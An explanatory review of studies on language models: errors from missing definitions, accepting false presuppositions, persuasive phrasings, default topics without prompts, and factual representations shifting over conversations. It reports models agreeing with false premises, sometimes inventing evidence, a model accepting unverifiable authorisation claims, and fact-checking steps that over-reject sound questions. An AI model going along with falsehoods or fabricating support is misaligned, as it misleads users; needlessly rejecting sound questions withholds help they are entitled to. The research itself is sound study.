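To measure how often missing definitions cause errors, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were made-up words, and others kept their usual meanings. Without seeing the definitions, the models answered multiple-choice questions with four options about short texts that used these terms. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

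| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Rarity can't explain this order, because the made-up words were the rarest. A made-up word has no pretrained meaning, so the model has to infer one from the surrounding text, but it can easily apply a common word's pretrained meaning, which is wrong in this case. The contrast is especially clear for GPT-6-astra, which almost never failed to apply a redefinition it could see, but got more than a third of these questions wrong when it couldn't see one.

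### Why the model's confidence is a poor warning

Asking the model again often doesn't help. With random sampling turned off, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions about the invented vocabularies wrong. Wu and Xiao then asked each question ten more times with sampling turned on. On 93 of the 229 questions (41%), the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times. Taking the most common of the ten answers corrected only 38% of the original errors, and 35% of those on common words with new meanings.

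(One detail of this test is odd. On another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten sampled answers were right. With sampling off, a model should give its most probable answer, so a different answer should rarely come up ten times in a row. Something else may have differed between the two runs, which makes the 41% less certain.)

If models were less confident when a definition was missing, a system could look up definitions only in those cases. Wu and Xiao tested whether two signs, low stated confidence and disagreement among ten answers, could identify DeepSeek's wrong answers. They calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong answer showed a stronger sign than a randomly chosen right one, so a useless sign would score 50% and a perfect one 100%. On common words with new meanings, disagreement scored 56% and low confidence 46%. On made-up words, low confidence scored about 72%. The model's stated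 confidence therefore gave some warning of errors when a term looked unfamiliar, but none when it looked ordinary.

They also tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score with each answer. On the invented vocabularies, its score rose from 64% without definitions to 82% with them. Part of this rise may have occurred because the definitions changed which questions Jev got wrong. But it suggests that confidence may be most useful after the model has the definition, which is too late to help decide when to look for one.

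### Where the missing definition has to come from

Supplying the original definitions fixed most of the errors on the invented vocabularies. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 70% to 97%. The definitions corrected 209 answers and made 6 right answers wrong. Short explanations that another model call had drafted from the source material worked nearly as well, at 95%.

Wu and Xiao also asked DeepSeek to explain each term from its own knowledge of trading or restaurants, then gave it that explanation along with the question. Accuracy was 71%, almost the same as with no explanation. The explanations corrected 86 answers but made 79 right ones wrong. This makes sense, because the model was drawing on the same general knowledge that had led to its wrong answers.

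Some of the improvement from the original definitions could have come from matching words, since a definition may share vocabulary with the right option. To reduce this problem, Wu and Xiao looked separately at 180 questions where none of the explanations overlapped with one option more than the others. On these, the original definition still raised accuracy from 62% with no explanation to 91%, while the model's own explanation lowered it to 54%.

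Definitions helped less with real contracts. On a sample that deliberately included many hard questions, they raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 79% to 84%, correcting 163 of its 320 errors but introducing 83 new ones. Contract definitions often refer to other clauses or exhibits, so the definition alone may not be enough. How the questions are written also matters. On a separate set of 671 contract questions built around the definitions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%.

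Models drafted nearly all of these questions and their answer keys, and some of the keys are bad. One author reviewed 27 questions from the whole study and judged that the source supported the key for 10, that 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source, and that 3 were borderline. Bad keys are more common in this sample than in the whole study, because it came mostly from questions on which two checking models had disagreed. But six of the nine contract questions in the sample had serious problems, and bad keys probably account for some of the errors that adding definitions did not fix.

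The keys for the invented vocabularies seem more reliable. The model that wrote those questions saw examples of the terms in use but not their definitions. DeepSeek, given the definitions, still agreed with 97% of the keys. Agreement would probably have been much lower if many of the keys had been wrong.

The study is therefore good evidence that strong models can follow a definition they see and still give confident wrong answers when one is missing. It is weaker evidence about whether they can notice that a definition is missing. The models had to choose one of four options, so they couldn't say that the passage was incomplete or ask for the rest of the contract. A lawyer who saw only the reporting clause wouldn't know what "Trademarks" covered either, but the capital letter would suggest that the contract defined the word. Wu and Xiao did not test whether a model that could search the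 whole contract would look for the definition.

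## Questions that take something for granted

Wu and Xiao's contract questions went wrong because the prompt left something out. A prompt can also imply something false without stating it. "How old is the king of France?" presupposes that France has a king, and anyone who answers "65" implicitly accepts this.

### Presupposition, common ground and accommodation

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. It normally remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question, so "The king of France isn't 65" and "Is the king of France 65?" both take for granted that France has a king. In these examples, the word "the" introduces the presupposition. Verbs such as "know" and "discover" also introduce presuppositions, so "Did voters discover that the party opposes border controls?" takes for granted that the party opposes them.

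In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Stalnaker explained presupposition in terms of common ground, the information that people in a conversation treat as shared. But speakers often presuppose things their hearers didn't know. If a colleague says "I have to pick up my sister", most people who didn't know about the sister add her to the common ground without objecting. David Lewis called this accommodation in his 1979 paper "Scorekeeping in a Language Game". He compared the state of a conversation to the score in a baseball game, except that the conversational score tends to change in whatever way makes what people say acceptable.

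Hearers also have to work out how much to take for granted. "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" takes for granted that John has a sister. "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" may take for granted only that he has a wetsuit if he dives. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared how 120 people and four models, including GPT-5, judged 90 sentences of this type. The models whose ratings were closest to people's often gave incoherent explanations, and those with better explanations gave ratings less like people's. A model can therefore match human judgements about a presupposition without reaching them by reasoning.

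A model can respond to the question about the king in three main ways. It can accept the assumption and answer ("65"), correct the assumption ("France has no king") or ask what the user means ("Do you mean the king in a novel?"). If the user is writing a novel, "the king of France" refers to a character and "65" may be a good answer.

### Direct and loaded questions about politics

A model might accept a false assumption because it doesn't know it's false. To check for this, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked models about the same facts directly and in loaded questions, which presuppose a falsehood. The facts were four parties' positions on 38 policy claims, taken from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German voting-advice tool.

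For example, the far-right party AfD supports permanent border controls between EU states. The researchers asked two direct questions, whether it is true that the AfD supports them and whether it is true that it does not. They also asked a loaded question, whether voters resented the fact that the AfD does not support them. They put each question three times, in German, to GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Human annotators then labelled the answers to the loaded questions, counting an admission of ignorance as a rejection.

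| Model | Direct questions right (answer is yes) | Direct questions right (answer is no) | Loaded: rejected | Loaded: accepted | Loaded: imprecise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 41.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 10.4% | 64.1% | 25.5% |

Llama did little better than chance on the direct questions, so ignorance could explain much of its trouble, but it can't fully explain GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it still rejected the false version all three times in only 53% of cases. When it answered at most one of the six correctly, it accepted the false version all three times in 85% of cases.

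Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models have picked up the human habit of avoiding contradiction to spare the other person's feelings. Their evidence is that GPT-4o and Mistral did much better on direct questions when the right answer was yes. This shows a tendency to agree, but not that politeness causes it. They also didn't test loaded questions with true presuppositions, so we can't tell whether a model is good at spotting falsehoods or just objects a lot. This matters for GPT-4o, which rejected false claims about the AfD fairly often even when its direct answers suggested that it was unsure of the facts.

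### Judging an answer and giving one

A model that has learned a fact but doesn't correct a user who assumes otherwise might still detect the problem in a finished answer. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested this with the same three models. They used the models' existing answers to loaded questions to measure their performance as speakers. To test the models as listeners, they gave them a question, its false presupposition and an answer, and asked whether the answer accepted the presupposition, rejected it or was unclear.

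All three models scored higher as listeners than as speakers on the party-position questions. GPT-4o rejected the presupposition in 38% of its own answers but gave 63% of answers the same label as the human annotators. The figures were 21% and 43% for Llama, and 10% and 38% for Mistral. On a second set of political prompts, GPT-4o did slightly better as a speaker (84%) than as a listener (78%).

The two kinds of score aren't directly comparable. Guessing among three labels would give 33%, so Mistral's 38% is hardly a sign of competence. GPT-4o's result is also less impressive than it looks. It rejected the presupposition in 60.9% of the cases it labelled correctly and in 4.9% of those it labelled wrongly. If it was labelling its own answers, as these figures suggest, it correctly labelled about 95% of its rejections but only about 41% of its other answers. In that case, when GPT-4o failed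 to correct a user, it usually mislabelled its answer too, even with the false presupposition spelled out. The study is stronger evidence that judging and answering are different skills than it is that models detect falsehoods but don't correct them.

Sieker and Zarrieß tested newer models only on other tasks, and the gap was sometimes reversed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose correctly between words such as "the" and "a", but they judged finished sentences correctly only 86% and 82% of the time.

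### Newer models

More recent models challenge false assumptions more often, though how much more depends on the test. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that cites evidence for the claim. In tests from December 2025, reasoning models failed to challenge between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B) of the false claims. GPT-5 Mini failed on 32%. Turning reasoning on raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

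At the strongest level, the reasoning models left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged. Some of these failures may be models carrying out a writing task, since users demanded articles in support of a claim and the scoring counts a one-sided article as agreement. That doesn't excuse all of them, because the models sometimes made up evidence, almost only at the two strongest levels.

Models have improved most visibly on questions that make no sense. BullshitBench puts 100 such questions, from fields like finance and medicine, to more than 80 models. Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted the nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time. Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, reports that the Claude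 4.5 and 4.6 series were far ahead of the rest. A critique called *BullshitBench v2* argues that the scoring rewards a flat refusal to engage, so the ranking partly reflects a style of reply.

The summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that in Anthropic's own test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 56.7% of false premises, Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0% and Mythos Preview rejected 80.0%. Later models haven't improved in every related respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

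False claims that are already in circulation may be easier to catch, since a model can look them up or its training data may include the rebuttal. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test in which the broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard used queries built on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

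Everyday misconceptions are harder to spot. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. As with missing definitions, signs of confidence in the answer barely separated false-premise questions from sound ones, scoring between 50% (chance) and 58% in all five models tested. When asked outright whether the question's premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and faulty ones 0.84.

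A model also seems more likely to accept a premise it needs. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compared unsupported premises that helped with the task against equally coherent ones that didn't, and found that models adopted only the useful ones. These premises also do the most damage, because the answer depends on them.

### Which phrasings persuade a model

Presupposing a falsehood is only one way to convey it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of expressing a belief, grouped into four linguistic dimensions:

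- Form: a plain statement, a presupposition, a supposition ("Suppose London is the capital of France"), a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and so on.
- Evidentiality, or where the information comes from: an authority, hearsay or someone's reported belief.
- Epistemic stance, or how certain the speaker is: "definitely" or "might".
- Tone, which ranges from formal to sarcastic to emotional.

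They applied all 19 to 3,458 false claims and tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion weights, from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. After each sentence they asked two yes/no questions, such as "Is London the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?". A model followed the context if it said yes to London and no to Paris, and followed its memory if it did the reverse. They left out facts that the model got wrong without the false sentence. The measure was

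context-following rate = context answers / (context answers + memory answers)

If a model gives 300 context answers, 600 memory answers and 100 inconsistent ones, the rate is 300/900, or 33%.

Commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority swayed the models significantly more than chance would predict, and weak claims with "might" swayed them less. Presuppositions did not stand out in either direction. So presupposing a falsehood doesn't seem to be an especially effective way to get a model to accept it, at least when the next question is directly about that falsehood.

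Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the context less often than smaller ones, much as larger models had kept using the ordinary value of π in the redefinition contest. Instruction-trained models also mostly followed it less often than base models. Qwen3 was an exception to both trends. Its instruction-trained versions followed the context at high rates at every size, and the 8B version's rate was about 11 points higher than its base model's.

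A high rate doesn't always mean the model was persuaded. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", it is reasonable for the model to accept London as the answer. "Remember that London is the capital of France" can also be read as an instruction about how to answer. "Might be London" allows that the capital is Paris, so a model that still answers Paris hasn't ignored the user. Some differences between phrasings may therefore reflect a sensible reading of each one.

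### Checking a fact nobody asked about

Models can also make the opposite mistake and check a claim when the question is about something else. Suppose a user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, put this kind of question to ten open models, with 500 true claims, 500 false ones and 18 expressions in place of "believe". The models could answer yes, no or undeterminable.

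The next table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the models. The last two columns are for prompts with an added instruction to check the fact or not to check it.

| Expression | True claims | False claims | False claims, told to check | False claims, told not to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 86.2% | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| vaguely remember | 83.2% | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
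| am 80% confident | 79.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| seriously doubt | 54.4% | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

*Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, an earlier version of the study with nine models, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It reports that telling models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. When the prompt used "believe" and gave no extra instruction, Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs, while the newer Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed 33%. The instruction not to check raised Qwen's figure to 96%. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed frontier models.

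In these errors, the model mistakes what the question is about. The question is about the user's belief, which the user has just stated, so a model can answer without knowing whether the belief is true. In one example, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B correctly objected that the pope was Urban II and that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule, but then wrongly answered no. It had misread the question, writing that "the question asks if the statement within it is true".

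The results for "seriously doubt" support this explanation. If a model judges whether the doubt is justified, it will say yes when X is false and no when X is true. Models should then do better on false claims than on true ones, the reverse of the usual pattern, and they did. The models' written reasoning also fits, since accuracy on false claims was 25% when they checked the fact in their reasoning and 76% when they didn't.

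The effect of the instruction is slightly weaker evidence, because the right answer was always yes. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first one, but the instruction might still have made models more likely to say yes to anything. Questions whose right answer is no, such as "I believe that X. Do I not believe that X?", would settle this, but Nguyen and Salim leave them to future work. Even so, the instruction removed most of the errors without adding any new facts about the user or X, which would be hard to explain if the models had lacked the ability or the knowledge.

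### When going along with the user is right

Most accommodation is harmless and useful. If a user asks "Why won't my strawberry charge?", the question takes for granted that the strawberry has a battery, and a helpful reply treats the word as the name of a device, even if the model has no record of such a device. Users also know more than a model does about their own sisters, plans and novels. Nguyen and Salim point out that someone taking notes or looking for emotional support may want an assistant to keep track of what they said and not correct it.

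*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that methods for rejecting false presuppositions consistently made models worse at questions whose presuppositions were true. On a realistic mix of questions with true and false presuppositions, overall accuracy fell. The main cause was a fact-checking step that rejected any presupposition it couldn't verify.

Whether a checking step improves a model's answers overall depends on how common false presuppositions are. Take 1,000 questions, a quarter of which contain a false presupposition, as in the Reddit collection. Suppose, as an invented example, that the step raises the share of these faulty questions that the model handles well from 40% to 60%, but lowers the share for sound questions from 90% to 82%. The model gains 50 good answers and loses 60. With this mix of questions, a method must gain more than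 three percentage points on faulty questions for every point it loses on sound ones to produce more good answers overall.

But counting every mistake equally understates the case for correction. "How many days before a flu jab should I stop my blood-pressure tablets?" assumes that people should stop taking them. A model that replies "two" gives unchecked medical advice, and the user will probably take the reply as confirmation that they should stop. The assumption also stays in the context, where it can affect later turns.

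Lachenmaier and colleagues go further and argue that a model shouldn't silently accept even a presupposition that it merely can't verify. That seems too strict as a general rule, since a model would then have to question any user who mentions a sister. The rule makes more sense for public facts that the answer depends on, such as a party's position on border controls. When a model can't verify such a fact, it can state its assumption ("If the AfD does oppose border controls, ...") or ask the user, either of which takes the user a few seconds.

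## What models write about when no topic is given

Unlike a question such as "Why won't my strawberry charge?", a prompt that consists only of "Actually," gives a model no subject or task. What the model writes next has to come mostly from its training, so researchers have used such openings to find out which topics models fall back on.

### Thirty-six openings

For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) wrote 36 openings that name no topic, six in each of six styles. The styles are conversational phrases ("Well,"), introductions to reasoning ("Let's break this down."), research-paper phrases ("This study analyzes"), statements ("I want to learn about something."), questions ("Shall we explore something?") and bare punctuation marks. They gave these openings to 16 open models from four families. All the models had been trained for chat, but the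 prompts left out the chat template. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 256,000 texts.

About 7% of the texts got stuck repeating a phrase, and Kwon and Zou cut these off where the repetition began. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, then labeled each text with a category, such as mathematics, and a subcategory, such as topology. It wrote the labels itself instead of choosing them from a fixed list.

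The texts ranged over law, cooking, archaeology and fashion, among many other subjects, but each family had its own tendencies.

| Family | Models | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts at advanced or expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen | 7 | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama | 5 | under 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% |

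GPT-OSS's output was 27.1% programming and 24.6% mathematics. Llama wrote most often about literature (9.1%), followed by psychology and philosophy. DeepSeek wrote about religion more than the other families, but it wrote about programming and mathematics four times as often as religion. Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that its training data contained a lot of them. A simple classifier identified the right family from a single text 80% of the time, whereas always guessing Qwen would be right about 44% of the time.

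A labeller that also wrote some of the texts might be biased towards its own favourite subjects. To check, Kwon and Zou had Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel 32,768 of the texts. Any two labellers agreed on 72% to 75% of them, and all three agreed on 63%. Many disagreements were between neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and biology. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of GPT-OSS's texts whichever model did the labelling, so that result seems reliable. Small differences, such as the one between Qwen and Llama on religion, are less certain, especially because the human check was only a rough look at about 200 labels. The difficulty ratings in the last column came from Claude, and Gemini's ratings showed smaller differences between model families.

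The style of the opening also affects the topic. The research-paper openings led to more medicine and biology, while the conversational, reasoning and punctuation openings led mostly to mathematics and programming, as one would expect if even "The findings demonstrate" is evidence about the kind of document it begins. Kwon and Zou split the openings at random into two halves with the same mix of styles, and the topics hardly differed between the halves. This shows that the choice of opening within a style doesn't matter much, but a different mix of styles would give different percentages. The figure of 27.1% therefore partly reflects the mix of styles in these 36 openings, not just GPT-OSS's prior odds.

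A model's default topics don't seem to show what it is good at. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, yet Kwon and Zou say it isn't necessarily worse than the other families on legal benchmarks. They give no scores, so the evidence is thin. But the conclusion is plausible, because a model answering a legal question doesn't have to bring up law on its own.

### What the chat template changes

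One GPT-OSS text begins "In fact, it's a known problem" and then gives a plan for a program that finds the cheapest route through a network, although nobody had mentioned a problem. Without a template, the model continues the opening as if it were part of a longer document, and here it made up the problem that "it" refers to.

With the template, models often responded to "Let's think step by step." with a short reply such as "What would you like to think through step by step?" Only the template differs, and it presents the opening as a user's message awaiting a reply. Because the message is incomplete, the model's reply is a question about what the user wants. The format alone can therefore assign the model the role of an assistant, without any instruction to be helpful.

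The template can do this only because chat training paired it with an assistant's replies. Kwon and Zou's method removes the template, but some habits from that training remain. Among the texts that got stuck, 27.8% of Qwen's and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's contained polite phrases such as "let me know" or "feel free to".

The template also narrows what models write when the request is clear but leaves the content open. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) asked for a random news item 1,024 times with a template and 1,024 times without. Without the template, the headlines covered sport, health, politics and other subjects, but with it almost all were about science. They ran similar tests with news, travel and books on five small chat models. They measured variety by the entropy of the labels given to the texts, which is zero when every text has the same label and highest when all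 labels are equally common. Variety was greater without the template in 12 of the 15 comparisons.

To find out which part of the template was responsible, Yun and colleagues tested two altered versions. One replaced the template's special markers with meaningless ones, and the other kept only the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both gave somewhat more variety than the full template, but much less than the bare request. So plain role labels, which also appear in ordinary transcripts, are enough to produce much of the effect without the exact markers used in chat training.

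Kwon and Zou found the same pattern with the request "Write a metaphor about time." With templates, 14 models mostly compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, the models also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The shared format may be part of the reason different chat models converge on the same idea.

### Free essays and free sessions

Another way to leave the topic open is to tell a model that it can choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Revealed Preferences* with 20 models from ten providers, in two settings. In the first, they told each model to write about anything it wanted, in any format and style. In the second, they used the prompt "You have some free time. Do whatever you'd like" and gave the model a computer terminal, web search and a way to end the session, with a limit of ten turns. Each model wrote 20 essays and had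 20 sessions, for a total of 400 of each.

Most of the essays had a similar tone. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 336 of the 400 (84%) "contemplative". The next most common labels were "whimsical" (19) and "lyrical" (17). The subjects varied more. Memory was the most common (38 essays), followed by attention (28), and other subjects included silence, stillness and imperfection. Few essays explained anything practical, although people often use these models for explanations.

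When given tools, different models did different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw Mandelbrot sets (intricate shapes generated by a simple formula) or run Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells evolve on a grid. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often had trouble using the tools and stopped early.

The tools probably had a large effect on the shift in topics from memory and silence to mathematics and space, since a model can't run the Game of Life without somewhere to run it. But the prompts also differed. "Write about anything", followed by a mention of style, sounds like a creative-writing exercise, and a reflective essay is a conventional response to that. "Free time" suggests a hobby. Giving the free-time prompt to models without tools would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

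Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would choose their free-essay subjects over other work. They had Llama 3.3 70B turn 20 of the models' free texts into questions in the style of the website Quora. An essay on fungi, for example, became a casual question about what makes fungi so special. Each model then saw pairs of questions drawn from these 20 "leisure" questions and 180 real ones in nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. From each pair, it picked the question it would rather answer and answered it. Nearly every model chose the leisure questions at the highest rate, often by a wide margin.

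This is better evidence of a preference than the essays, because the models chose the same subjects in a different format and over alternatives. However, the leisure questions were the only artificial ones. The models also favoured well-written questions and requests to explain a concept, and the fungi question is a request to explain something. Real questions on the same subjects, matched for quality, would make a fairer comparison.

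### Two copies with no task

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which two copies of the model talked to each other with no user to supply a topic, after a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. In a set of 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average. Most conversations then moved on to gratitude and to spiritual or poetic language, and some ended in emojis or blank messages. Anthropic calls this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it did not train the model for it.

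The models may talk about consciousness partly because two AI systems with no task have little in their context to discuss except that they are two AI systems. The later drift needs a different explanation, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that a slight bias grows when a model keeps building on its own output. In an invented example, the odds of a spiritual message start at 1 to 99 and each message multiplies them by 1.2. The probability is still under 4% after seven messages but about 71% after 30. This fits another of Anthropic's results, that when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual phase.

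Conversations between other models don't all end up on the same subject. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran 60-message conversations between copies of seven models, each starting from "Hello!" and an open-ended prompt. Four of them (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5) reached the spiritual phase within the first half. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

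The most common topic has also changed between models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of a later Anthropic test with 200 conversations per model, lists the most common topic for five Claude models.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
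| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | about 50% |

Opus 4's 35% is much lower than the 90% to 100% in the original report. The earlier figure included any conversation that explored consciousness or the model's own nature, while the later one seems to be based on a single main topic per conversation. All five topics are still close to the model's own situation. Mythos Preview, for instance, often discussed whether its uncertainty about its experience was genuine or performed.

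### Preferences or traces of training

These default topics might reflect stable preferences, the training data and the format, or both. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, which training could produce, much as upbringing produces people's tastes. A more useful question is whether a default topic also influences a model's choices in other settings or appears only where the format makes it a likely continuation.

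The second answer seems to fit Kwon and Zou's topics better. The models had no alternatives to choose between, and adding a template replaced the programming problems and Bible verses with a question to the user. Qwen's exam questions and the leftover chat phrases also look like copies of familiar kinds of text. One DeepSeek text reproduced a file layout for storing conversations, with a mathematics question labelled as coming from a human and its solution labelled "gpt".

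The evidence on free choice is more mixed. The leisure questions support the idea of a preference. So do Anthropic's automated safety tests, since Opus 4 reached the spiritual phase within 50 turns in about 13% of them even though it had been assigned a task or role. But Anthropic found no consistent preference between topics when it had Opus 4 choose between pairs of tasks and complete one. Those topics were broad, such as science and the humanities, so the test could have missed a preference for consciousness in particular. Wang and colleagues also cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to get models to work harder by using the models' preferences as incentives and found no reliable effect.

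A model may prefer some topics even if it writes about different ones in different settings, just as a person may read novels on trains and write programs at a desk. A better test would vary the template, the tools and the wording separately for one model, and check whether its ranking of topics stays the same. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to avoid long versions of tedious tasks, so researchers could also offer a model a leisure question on condition that it first sorts 160 words into alphabetical order. If it accepted that condition for leisure questions but not for equally well-written questions on other subjects, likely continuation of the prompt would be a poor explanation for its choice.

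Finding out where the topics come from requires other evidence. Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare, and Kwon and Zou studied only models with chat training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared a base and a chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, but they measured how good or safe the models rated the world, not what they wrote about. Running the 36 openings on pairs of base and chat models would show which topics appear only after chat training. Developers can also use influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples contributed to an output. According to *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?*, Anthropic applied this method to Mythos Preview's statements of uncertainty about its own experiences, which is also the main subject of its conversations with itself.

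## Conversations that change what a model says and represents as true

When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, the topic changed over time. A long conversation can also change a model's answer to a fixed question, such as whether it has experiences or whether a city should allow a noisy protest. Sometimes the model's representations change along with its answer.

### A direction for factual answers

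Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such changes in Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model with 27 billion weights. They began with generic yes/no questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the conversation, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?". A language model wrote each question and then a version with the opposite answer, so "yes" and "no" were right equally often and a probe couldn't succeed just by telling the two words apart.

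They gave Gemma every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if it had already answered, and recorded the vector h at the answer word. This let them see how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. On 90% of the questions, they fitted a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones:

φ = w · h + b

The learned numbers in w define a direction in vector space, and φ measures how far along it the answer's vector lies. A higher φ means the answer looks more factual.

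To summarise a whole set of questions, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)], where the sum runs over the questions

Suppose "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound. The question then adds 3 − (−2) = 5 to the margin. If "No" scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2 after a conversation, the question adds −3 instead. A negative total means the direction now scores wrong answers higher than right ones overall. Taking the difference also removes any shift that affects both answers equally. This helped because one of the conversations lowered the scores of both right and wrong answers.

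### Opposite day

The first test used a short prompt in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model then gives two false answers as examples, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before this prompt, the direction cleanly separated right from wrong answers to new science questions, but by the end of it the margin between them was negative. A direction fitted to questions about ethics reversed in the same way. Both reversals also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

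This doesn't necessarily mean that the model started to represent falsehoods as true. Chat training encourages true answers, so in ordinary prompts the factual answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. A probe fitted only on ordinary prompts may have picked up which answer the model is supposed to give, and that does reverse on opposite day.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this ambiguity with a game in which a model had to report a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally but the opposite to a rival. A probe fitted only on exchanges with allies ranked the true values almost perfectly backwards in exchanges with rivals, while a probe fitted on both kinds ranked them perfectly. So a reversed score doesn't show that a model has lost the information about what is true.

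Lampinen and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, still labelled by the real facts. The new direction had to score the factually correct answer higher whether or not the prompt told the model to say the opposite. They used this direction in the rest of their factuality experiments.

### Two replayed conversations

They then gave Gemma two prewritten conversations, as though it had taken part in them. One was an excerpt from a conversation, published in an earlier study, in which a different model discussed whether it was conscious. The other was a role play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After each turn, they measured the margin for the generic questions and for questions on the conversation's subject, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective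 experiences).

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the subject became negative in both conversations, even though the direction had been trained to withstand opposite day. Gemma's answers changed similarly, and the table gives the share of them that matched the answers counted as factual.

| Questions | Empty context | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
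|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

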